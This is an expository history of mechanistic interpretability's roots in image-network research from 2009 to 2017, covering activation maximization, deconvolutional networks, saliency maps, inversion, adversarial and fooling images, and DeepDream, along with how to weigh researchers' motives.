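# The origins of mechanistic interpretability in vision research and AI safety

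## What mechanistic interpretability is and how its origins can be judged

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal parts and the connections between them, instead of only comparing inputs with outputs. Neural networks are the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots. The researchers developed their methods on image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph, and began applying them to language models in 2021. Chris Olah, then at the AI company OpenAI, coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), but many of the methods are older than the name.

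Some of the people in the early history of mechanistic interpretability were computer vision and machine learning researchers who wanted to know why their networks worked. Others feared that advanced AI might one day act against its makers' intentions, and hoped that looking inside it would help. It is hard to judge how much each group contributed without some idea of what they were studying.

### From pixels to class scores

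An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, with one number each for red, green and blue at every position. It outputs a list of scores, one for each possible class. The network's layers in between each compute new numbers from the previous layer's output.

The elementary step is simple. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

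activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. The result is the unit's activation. Engineers call the function that replaces negative values with zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For example, a unit might take three gray pixels in a row as inputs, with weights −1, 0 and +1 and no constant. If the pixels have brightness 10, 10 and 200, the activation is 190. If their order is reversed, the sum is −190, which the ReLU turns into 0. An evenly lit patch also gives 0. The unit is therefore a small edge detector that responds to a step from dark on the left to light on the right.

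A convolutional network applies each of its detectors, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. The detector across all positions is called a channel, and the detector at a single position is a neuron (much of the literature uses "neuron" for both). A layer holds many channels, and a channel in the next layer takes input from all of them within a small window. If the window is five positions wide and five high, a 5×5 grid of weights links each channel in one layer to each channel in the next. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of one image network, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a positive weight as exciting the later neuron and a negative weight as inhibiting it. Detectors in later layers can build on those in earlier ones. In the network they studied, they found edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels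 in later layers.

During training, a computer sets the weights automatically. It runs a labeled photograph through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It uses gradients to determine the direction of each adjustment. A gradient is the rate at which one number in the calculation changes when another changes slightly. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, calculates the gradient of the error for every weight in a single pass from the output back toward the input.

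Researchers can also hold the weights fixed and compute gradients for the pixels. In the edge detector above, with pixels at 10, 10 and 200, the gradient is −1 for the left pixel, 0 for the middle one and +1 for the right one, so brightening the right pixel raises the activation and brightening the left one lowers it. With the pixels reversed, all three gradients are zero, because the sum is too far below the ReLU's threshold for a small change to matter. The gradients therefore don't show that the bright left pixel is keeping the detector off. Any method that relies on gradients has this limitation, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to one image.

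### ImageNet and InceptionV1

Most of the early work used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014. The yearly competition built on it used 1,000 of those categories. The organizers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels. Dogs are heavily represented, and in a 2012 side contest entrants had to tell 120 breeds apart. Olah and colleagues think this is why the network they studied contained so many dog detectors.

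That network was InceptionV1, which Google researchers entered in the 2014 competition under the name GoogLeNet. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) said they aimed for accuracy and efficiency. In most experiments they limited the network to 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, and they reported using twelve times fewer parameters than the 2012 winner. The network is built mainly from Inception modules. Each module applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side, along with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small window, and stacks the results into one layer. As *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018) explains, this lets a single layer recognize patterns of different sizes.

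The dimensions that Szegedy and colleagues give for each stage make it possible to follow one photograph through:

| Stage | Positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224×224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 |
| Second convolution stage | 56×56 | 192 |
| Inception modules 3a and 3b | 28×28 | 256, then 480 |
| Inception modules 4a to 4e | 14×14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| Inception modules 5a and 5b | 7×7 | 832, then 1,024 |
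| Average over all positions | 1×1 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | 1×1 | 1,000 |

The grid of positions shrinks as the number of channels grows, so the network loses detail about where things are but can detect more kinds of things. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

The network was small enough that people could hope to understand it. Module 3b, which later papers label mixed3b, has 376,320 neurons but only 480 channels, so there are 480 different detectors to study. The nine modules together output 5,488 channels. The parameter counts for all stages add up to about 6.8 million, which is a lot, but a patient team can look at every channel. Olah and colleagues wrote that they had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons.

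### Reverse engineering as the aim

Olah's informal note from June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an engineer tries to work out what the program does from its machine code alone. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to its variables. A weight means little until the researcher knows what the two channels it connects detect, just as a line such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. The analogy is appealing because the weights are a finite description that covers every possible image, and there are far too many images to check the network on each one.

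A saliency map might show that the pixels around the wheels raised a network's score for "car" in one photograph. A mechanistic account would identify the channels that detect wheels and windows, and the weights that combine them into a car detector.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that the boundary is not clean, because researchers can apply the same scoring methods to hidden channels and to pixels. The survey counts an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a network's internals and makes causal claims based on interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead distinguishes the field by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its strong motivation toward AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic", one of which depends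 on the community a paper's authors belong to.

The definition of mechanistic interpretability partly determines what counts as its origin. A definition that includes the safety motive excludes a vision researcher who did identical work out of curiosity, and defining the field by community has a similar effect. It is safer to define the field by its aim, as the attempt to recover from a network's weights and activations the steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. This definition is still vague at the edges. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description," so it remains a judgment call whether an early picture of what some channel responds to is part of the field or only a forerunner.

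### Five kinds of evidence about a field's origin

At least five kinds of evidence can show where a research field came from: the methods it adopted, its researchers' training, the places where they worked and published, their funding, and the reasons they gave for their work. These often suggest different origins. Molecular biology is a useful comparison because historians have studied its origins several times.

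Borrowed methods are one kind of evidence about a field's origins. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, describes a science that grew up around X-ray crystallography, ultracentrifuges and electron microscopes, machines that needed physicists and chemists to run them. Interpretability also borrowed methods from other fields. Olah and colleagues used seven tests to argue that certain channels detect curves, and they credited three of those tests to visual neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders, a later tool for separating mixed-up features, to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. Such borrowing is easy to trace because authors cite the methods they use. But a borrower's purpose may be quite different from the inventor's, so a borrowed method is much stronger evidence of intellectual influence than of motive.

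A researcher's training is harder to interpret than it seems. Rheinberger's list of the founders of molecular biology includes the physicist Max Delbrück, the chemist Erwin Chargaff and the medical doctor Salvador Luria. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort interpretability papers by their lead authors' backgrounds, separating those who entered through the mechanistic or AI alignment community from those with close ties to the established language-processing community. This works for telling the two communities apart, but it is less useful for explaining why anyone did the work, since a person with a vision doctorate may worry about advanced AI, and a person who worries about advanced AI may well study vision. Around 2020 there was an obvious reason to study vision, because by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account "machine learning" still mostly meant image classification. They cite a count of papers at a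 leading machine learning conference that year, in which more than three times as many referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main language-processing ones. Since images were the default subject, choosing to work on them reveals little about a researcher's motives.

Where research was published and discussed helps show who the researchers' readers and colleagues were. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 in Distill, an online machine learning journal. Soon afterward Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, recommended it on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people working on AI safety, and praised it as a step toward making machine learning more like a natural science. The article therefore had two audiences, and a historian who looked at only one site would get the history wrong.

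A funder can even give a field its name. In 1938 Warren Weaver, who directed natural science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation, became the first person to use "molecular biology" for a broad research program, according to Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*. Weaver paid physicists, chemists and mathematicians to take up biological problems. The Rockefeller Archive Center attributes the foundation's interest partly to its general strategy, since studying small components to affect the larger whole resembled its search for the "root causes" of social problems. A crystallographer could take the grant without caring about that strategy. It is even harder to infer researchers' aims from corporate money, because a grant usually comes with a stated purpose, while a salary at Google or OpenAI pays for whatever the employee happens to be doing, which may have little to do with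 the company's mission statement.

The reasons researchers gave for their work are the most direct evidence of its origins, but also the easiest to shape. Scott Frickel, a sociologist whom Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, and his co-author Neil Gross argue that new scientific movements succeed partly by framing their ideas to fit the concerns of the people they need to win over. They offered this as a starting point drawn from case studies, so it should not be given too much weight. In *Zoom In*, for example, Olah and colleagues defend their work by analogy with the microscope and cell biology, and give no safety reason. They may have had none in mind, or they may have been writing for machine learning researchers and addressing the objection those readers were most likely to raise. They mention that interpretability researchers worry that others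 do not take them seriously as scientists, but the essay alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Talks, interviews and posts from the same years help more than later recollections, which were written by people who knew how the field had developed.

Some of the conflict between these kinds of evidence is to be expected, because they date from different times. A method may be decades old when a new group picks it up. A researcher finishes training years before choosing a topic, large funding often comes after the first results, and people restate their reasons for each new audience. Convert and Heilbron (2007), in *Where did the new economic sociology come from?*, argue that all new research fields arise when fairly diverse researchers regroup under a single label. If they are right, mixed origins are normal, and the task is to work out what each source contributed.

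### Whether the field would have arisen anyway

Where a field came from and whether it would have existed without the people who built it are separate questions that need different evidence. Independent discovery is evidence on the second question. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that researchers there found sparse autoencoders useful "in parallel with others." Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that people who study language models under the mechanistic label have often reinvented methods that language-processing researchers already had. In the early 1990s, researchers extracted small finite-state machines from trained recurrent networks, and Barez and colleagues see echoes of that work in today's search for circuits.

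Cases like these suggest that people with no interest in AI risk could have developed the ideas. They do not show who did develop them on image networks, or how much later someone else would have done so.

### Separating the motives

Suppose a researcher finds that a network recognizes boats mostly by the water around them. An engineer wants to know this to debug the network, and a customer wants to know it to decide whether to trust the system. Someone else is curious how training produced the shortcut. If the shortcut involved people's skin color instead of water, it would be a fairness problem. A researcher worried about advanced AI might treat this case as practice for a harder one, in which a capable system has learned something other than what its makers intended and its answers don't reveal this.

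The same finding serves all of these purposes, so authors often list several together. Amodei names misaligned AI, misuse, legal requirements to explain decisions such as mortgage assessments, scientific insight, and the question of whether AI systems might be sentient as reasons for the same research. Bereska and Gavves assign different purposes to different methods. In their account, methods that score the input serve validation, compliance, trust and the detection of bias, while mechanistic work serves AI safety. It would be a mistake to apply this 2024 view to papers written before the two kinds of work had separated.

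An author who calls an application "safety-critical" may be worried about an ordinary malfunction, such as a driving system missing a pedestrian. Engineers worried about such failures long before anyone worked on AI alignment. A paper with this concern is evidence of interest in reliability. It counts as safety-motivated only if the author also cites the harm that advanced AI could do by pursuing something its makers did not intend as a reason for the work.

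## The first methods for looking inside image networks, 2009 to 2015

The weights in a network's first layer are easy to draw as a picture because each one applies to a single pixel. A small edge detector with weights −1, 0 and +1, for example, appears as a dark, a gray and a bright pixel in a row. The weights of a third-layer unit apply to second-layer units instead, so drawing them doesn't produce a recognizable image. Between 2009 and 2015, researchers in machine learning and computer vision developed several ways to produce pictures of what these deeper layers represent.

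### Activation maximization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated the question of what a unit responds to as an optimization problem. They looked for the input that excites the unit most:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, and ‖x‖ is the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The length has to be fixed because otherwise an image could often excite a unit more just by having larger pixel values.

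Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels and, with the network's weights fixed, computed the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the pixels. They moved the image a small step along the gradient, rescaled it to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising. The alternative of collecting the training images that excited the unit most would have required them to decide how many to keep and guess which part of each image mattered.

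Their networks were deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two designs that learn from unlabeled images, rather than the ImageNet classifiers of later work. They trained them on 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starting images, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. For some third-layer units trained on digits, the search produced shapes like incomplete digits. In the networks trained on natural patches, some deeper units responded to gratings and others to corners. The team also fed the pattern found for each unit to the other units, and most patterns excited mainly the unit they came from.

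They also found that a network's first layer can be a poor guide to what the network has learned. The first-layer weights of a deep belief network trained on natural images looked poor, and they wrote that they might have dismissed the model from those weights alone. But the pictures from its second and third layers showed that it had learned something much more interesting. The method was fragile, however. When they enlarged the patches to 20×20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked before only because their images were so simple.

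*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the technique, credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing activation maximization. The idea of a preferred stimulus was older. A Stanford web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, shows similar pictures and cites both the 2009 report and a 2006 article on receptive fields in the journal *Neural Computation*. Erhan's team compared their approach to how neuroscientists study single neurons in the brain, and said it had the same limitations.

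### The deconvolutional network

By 2013 researchers had a much more impressive network to explain, AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had built. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called it "deeply unsatisfactory" that nobody clearly understood why such networks worked, because researchers could then improve them only by trial and error.

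They ran a real photograph through the network, chose one activation in some layer, and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they sent the chosen activation back to the pixels, reversing each of the network's operations in turn. To undo max pooling, they recorded where the largest value in each window had been and put the signal back in the same place. They replaced negative values with zero, because activations in this network are never negative. Finally, they applied each filter flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads the signal over the inputs that fed the activation, in proportion to the weights. The result looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Unlike activation maximization, this method needs a photograph, and each result describes only one activation in that photograph.

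For a sample of channels, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest responses in 50,000 validation images beside the original image patches. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colors, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to printed text. Layer 4 had detectors for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards. The nine patches for one layer-5 channel seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

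Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to debug AlexNet. Its first-layer filters captured very coarse and very fine patterns but little in between, and its second layer showed artifacts that they traced to the first layer's stride, the number of pixels a filter moves at each step. They shrank the filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and cut the stride from 4 to 2. Their copy of AlexNet left the correct class out of its top five guesses for 18.1% of validation images, compared with 16.5% for the new network. The new network also had denser connections in three later layers, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the changes the pictures suggested.

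Zeiler and Fergus checked their reconstructions by sliding a gray square across a photograph and recording the network's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". Activity in the strongest layer-5 channel also fell when the square covered the region highlighted in that channel's reconstruction, which is good evidence that the reconstruction was accurate. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the final answer depended most on the wheel, so the strongest channel does not always determine the answer. Barez and colleagues include the paper in the history of mechanistic interpretability, although it predates the term.

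### Class images and saliency maps

A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to an ImageNet classifier. Because labels had guided the training, they knew which output unit stood for which class. For a class c with score S_c they looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The second term penalizes large pixel values, which serves the same purpose as the fixed length in the 2009 method. They maximized the raw class score rather than the final probability, because a search can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. The resulting images combined several aspects of a class, with recognizable parts such as dog faces and fox ears repeated across the frame.

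Their other method explains the score of a single photograph. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given photograph I₀ it behaves approximately like one:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

One backward pass computes w, the gradient of the score with respect to the image. Each pixel has three gradients, one per color, and the saliency map shows the largest absolute value among them. Bright pixels are those where a small change would alter the score a lot.

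Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to find objects. They treated the top 5% of pixels as part of the object and the bottom 30% as background, used a color-based segmentation program to classify the rest, and drew a box around the largest connected region. The segmentation was necessary because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, the method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That is a respectable result for a network trained without boxes, and it beat the 50.0% error of the group's own 2012 entry, which was trained with them.

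They also showed that the deconvolutional method computes nearly the same thing as the gradient, differing only at the ReLU. Backpropagation blocks the backward signal wherever the unit was off for this photograph, while the deconvolutional network blocks it wherever it is negative. For example, if a signal of −3 arrives at a unit that was on, backpropagation passes it along and the deconvolutional network replaces it with zero. If a signal of +3 arrives at a unit that was off, backpropagation replaces it with zero and the deconvolutional network passes it along.

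*xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods in computer vision, traces saliency maps back to this paper and describes maps made from raw gradients as often noisy. Researchers later developed cleaner versions, but others tested them and found that some barely depended on the network's weights.

### A worked example

A function of three inputs is enough to show how these methods can disagree:

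f(a, b, c) = ReLU(2a − b) + 0.5c

At a = 1, b = 1 and c = 6, the ReLU receives 1 and passes it on, c adds 3, and the output is 4.

| Calculation | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Best input of length 1 | 0.87 | −0.44 | 0.22 |

The gradient shows which input would change the output most if it changed slightly, and the answer is a. A saliency map of the 2013 kind ignores signs, so it would show 2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value divides up the present output instead. The three products add up to 4, and c accounts for 3 of it. (The sum matches the output here because f has no added constants. In most networks it would not.)

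Setting inputs to zero, similar to the gray square method, gives a different result. Without a, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the total falls by only 1, whereas the product assigned 2 to a. The two would match if the function stayed linear as a fell to zero, but the ReLU's output reaches 0 when a is only halfway there.

Activation maximization does not use the present input. Among all inputs of length 1, the one that gives the highest output, about 2.29, is proportional to (2, −1, 0.5). It points in the same direction as the gradient only because f is linear while the ReLU is on. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the gradient at a given image can point in a very different direction from the best input. A search can also get stuck. If it starts where the ReLU is off, for example with a negative and b positive, only c has a nonzero gradient, and the search approaches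 (0, 0, 1), where the output is only 0.5. Using several random starts, as Erhan and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. A heatmap labeled "importance" could highlight either a or c, so a reader would need to know which formula produced it.

### Inverting a representation

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of a photograph survives at each layer. They recorded the activations Φ₀ that a photograph produced in one layer, then started from random noise and searched for an image x that produced nearly the same activations:

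x* = arg min ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch. In the function above, (1, 1, 6), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 8) all give an output of 4, so nobody could tell from the output which input produced it. Similarly, many images match the same activations in a deep layer, and the differences between these images show what the layer discarded.

The term R(x) steers the search toward images that look natural. Its main part, total variation, penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. With plain differences, a jump from 0 to 10 adds 10 to the penalty whether it happens in one step or in two steps of 5. Reconstructions made with this penalty had isolated spikes. With squared differences, one step adds 100 and two steps add only 50. Squaring removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

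They tested this on a close copy of AlexNet with 100 photographs. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were faithful to the photograph, though they grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the next layers, which have 4,096 units each, were collages of parts similar to those in the original. A few elements were still recognizable in reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores, where one flamingo was reconstructed as several in different places. The network had evidently kept information about what was in the picture but lost much of the information about where it was. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the inversion and could recover colors and rough outlines even from the class probabilities.

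An important weakness of Mahendran and Vedaldi's readable pictures is that they owed part of their realism to the strong penalty used to make them, and it is hard to say how much. For the class scores, that penalty left an average error of 8.5%, where 100% is the average distance between two different photographs' activations. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%. Greatly weakening the penalty produced images that closely matched the activations but hardly resembled natural images.

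Mahendran and Vedaldi cite earlier work on inverting networks from 1986 and 1989. They contrasted their question, which was what information a network's output preserves, with that of Zeiler and Fergus, who studied how a network arrives at an output.

### Random directions and adversarial examples

Most of this work assumed that single units are the right things to study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked at the images that most activated a single unit, as others had done, and then at the images that scored highest on a random weighted sum of all the units in the layer. Both methods rank images along a direction in the space of the layer's activations. In a layer with two units, ranking by the first alone uses the direction (1, 0), and ranking by 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second uses the direction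 (0.6, 0.8).

In networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the images that scored highest along a random direction had as much in common as the images that most activated a single unit. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The team concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in individual units. They added that inspecting units had so far been of little use except to confirm certain intuitions.

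This challenged the unit-by-unit approach, but the evidence was limited. The team judged the rows of images by eye and did not count how often units and random directions made sense. If a layer already places similar images close together, the images farthest along almost any direction will be similar. Random directions would then look meaningful even if units were better. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later reported in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons did. The idea that features are directions has lasted better than the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a now common hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has neurons, with each feature a direction nearly at right angles to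 the others.

The same 2013 paper introduced adversarial examples. For an image x and a wrong label l, the team looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give that label:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They could only solve this problem approximately, but they found a change that worked for every image they tried. AlexNet labeled all the altered photographs in one set of examples "ostrich", though the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which a person could hardly see.

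The changes also carried over to other networks. The team trained separate networks on each half of the 60,000 digit training images. Changes designed for a network trained on one half made a network trained on the other half misclassify 5.9% of images, or 43% when the changes were enlarged. Random noise of the same larger size caused an error rate of only 2.7%. The vulnerability therefore can't just be an accident of how one network was trained.

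This was a problem for activation maximization, which also follows gradients through pixel space. If a search can make a network label a photograph "ostrich" without adding anything that looks like an ostrich, it can also excite a unit without showing what normally excites it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that a search with no constraints mostly produces noise and high-frequency patterns, which they thought were closely related to adversarial examples.

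### Confident answers to unrecognizable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images without starting from a photograph. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that score best. The score was AlexNet's confidence in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although static-like images for 45 classes scored at least 99%. With an encoding that favors symmetry and repetition, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images scored above 99.99%, but a person who didn't know the class could not have recognized the object.

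The images did share some features with the classes the network assigned them. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Removing copies of a repeated element usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that the network relied on local features and made little use of an object's overall structure. Their main explanation was that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that real photographs of starfish occupy, and it gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region even if the image looks nothing like a photograph.

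They also made such images by gradient ascent, following Simonyan and colleagues, and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were mostly unrecognizable. They maximized the class probability, which Simonyan's team had deliberately avoided, so this was not an exact replication. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognize but slightly lowered the confidence. Mahendran and Vedaldi's errors show the same trade-off. In both cases the best-scoring image was harder to read than one that scored slightly worse, so making a readable picture of a unit requires adding assumptions about what images look like.

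Retraining on the fooling images didn't help a digit classifier, even after 15 rounds. For the ImageNet network, a single round cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. Other researchers looked for better penalties. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, combined several to get clearer pictures.

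### Who did this work, and why

| Work | Authors' field and base | Where it appeared | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | Machine learning, Montreal | Technical report and workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, 2009 | Compare deep networks and learn why they work |
| Zeiler and Fergus | Computer vision and machine learning, New York University | European Conference on Computer Vision, 2014 | Explain good performance, debug and improve designs |
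| Simonyan and colleagues | Computer vision, Oxford | Machine learning conference ICLR, 2014 | See what a network has learned about a class, and locate objects |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Machine learning, at Google, Facebook, New York University and Montreal | Preprint, 2013 | Understand counterintuitive properties of networks |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Computer vision, Oxford | Computer vision conference CVPR, 2015 | Understand what image representations retain |
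| Nguyen and colleagues | Machine learning and evolutionary computation, Wyoming and Cornell | CVPR, 2015 | Find differences between machine and human vision |

These researchers were a small group, and several of them worked on more than one of the papers. Dumitru Erhan, who led the 2009 report, was working at Google by 2013, when he co-wrote the paper on adversarial examples. He also co-wrote the InceptionV1 paper. Rob Fergus worked on both the deconvolutional network and the adversarial examples, and Andrea Vedaldi worked on both saliency maps and inversion.

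The researchers acknowledged funding from ordinary sources. Zeiler and Fergus thanked the US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research and the Sloan Foundation's fellowship program. The European Research Council supported the saliency work, and the chip maker NVIDIA donated a graphics card. In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), a follow-up to the inversion paper, Vedaldi acknowledged support from the European Research Council and Mahendran from the oil company BP. A NASA fellowship paid for Jason Yosinski's part in the study of fooling images.

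None of the six papers mentions the danger that advanced AI might pursue something its makers did not intend. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, but their concerns were about security and reliability in existing products. They worried that someone could use fooling images to get past a facial-recognition camera, manipulate a search engine's rankings or attack "safety-critical" systems such as driverless cars.

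Researchers don't always state all their motives in a conference paper, but in these cases their actions fit the reasons they gave. Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures to redesign a network, and Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a competition. Curiosity and the wish for better vision systems are enough to explain all six papers.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, two Oxford researchers, ended their paper with a plan to find groups of neurons that encode parts of objects, and to "establish sub-networks that capture different details of the image." They came to this plan by asking an ordinary question about image representations. Olah and colleagues set out to do something close to it in *Zoom In* more than five years later.

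## From DeepDream to feature visualization, 2015 to 2017

The Oxford experiments on inverting networks soon had an effect outside academic vision research. In June 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, software engineers at Google, and Chris Olah, an intern there, published photographs in which clouds had turned into animals and horizons into rows of towers. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented the pictures as the product of simple techniques for seeing what goes on inside an image network.

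They began by generating images for classes such as "banana", much as Simonyan's team had done. The images came out poorly until they constrained them to have statistics like those of natural photographs, in which neighboring pixels are correlated. Their pictures for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without one. Testing the network on similar photographs would not have revealed the problem, because those photographs would also have included the arm.

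### What DeepDream maximizes

The animals in the clouds came from a different objective. Instead of choosing a class, the team chose a layer and amplified whatever it already detected in a photograph. They released the code two weeks later, in a post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka titled *DeepDream* (2015). The notebook that came with it, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, treats all the activations in one layer as a single long list and makes the list's length as large as possible. This amounts to

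maximize ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

where the a's are the layer's activations for the current image. The derivative of this sum with respect to any activation is the activation itself. If a dog-ear detector is at 4 and a wheel detector is at 1, a change that raises the first by 0.1 adds about 0.4 to the total, and one that raises the second by 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The search therefore strengthens mostly what is already strong. A cloud that slightly excites a bird detector becomes a little more like a bird, which excites the detector more at the next step.

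The default settings use a middle layer of InceptionV1 with 512 channels. The code applies jitter, randomly shifting the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction before each step and shifting it back afterward. The code also rescales each step so that pixels change by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The DeepDream code works at four image sizes, or octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. For the sample photograph of a sky, 1,024 pixels wide, it starts with a copy about 373 pixels wide and alters it in ten steps. It then subtracts the unaltered copy to isolate the added details, enlarges them, adds them to a larger copy of the photograph, and repeats the process. The detectors cover a fixed number of pixels, so they span a larger part of the scene on the smallest copy. The code can form a large animal there and add fur and eyes at the later sizes.

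Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka wrote that these techniques could help people understand how networks classify images, improve their designs and check what they had learned. They also wondered whether artists might use them. Neither post mentions any danger from AI. DeepDream was a crude way to understand a network because it amplifies all of a layer's channels at once, so a dog's face in the result does not show which channel detects dogs. Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that it gave a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features were.

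### Mordvintsev's own account

Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that DeepDream started as research for him. He said he woke from a nightmare and, at 2 a.m., tried an experiment he had been considering for some time. He wanted a network to add detail to a photograph, a task called super-resolution. The network added details, but not the ones he expected.

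The historian of science Arthur I. Miller writes in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev had a master's degree in computer science and had worked in a computer vision group before Google hired him in Zurich. He thought of himself as "a computer vision guy", but Google assigned him to SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. Google let engineers spend a fifth of their time on other projects, and Mordvintsev used his to study neural networks. He got ideas for how to proceed from an Oxford team's papers.

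Mordvintsev and the Oxford team of Mahendran and Vedaldi all kept the network's weights fixed and changed the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image that matched a photograph's activations, while Mordvintsev tried to increase the activations. Miller is wrong to say that the Oxford team adjusted the weights and that Mordvintsev's great idea was to change the image instead.

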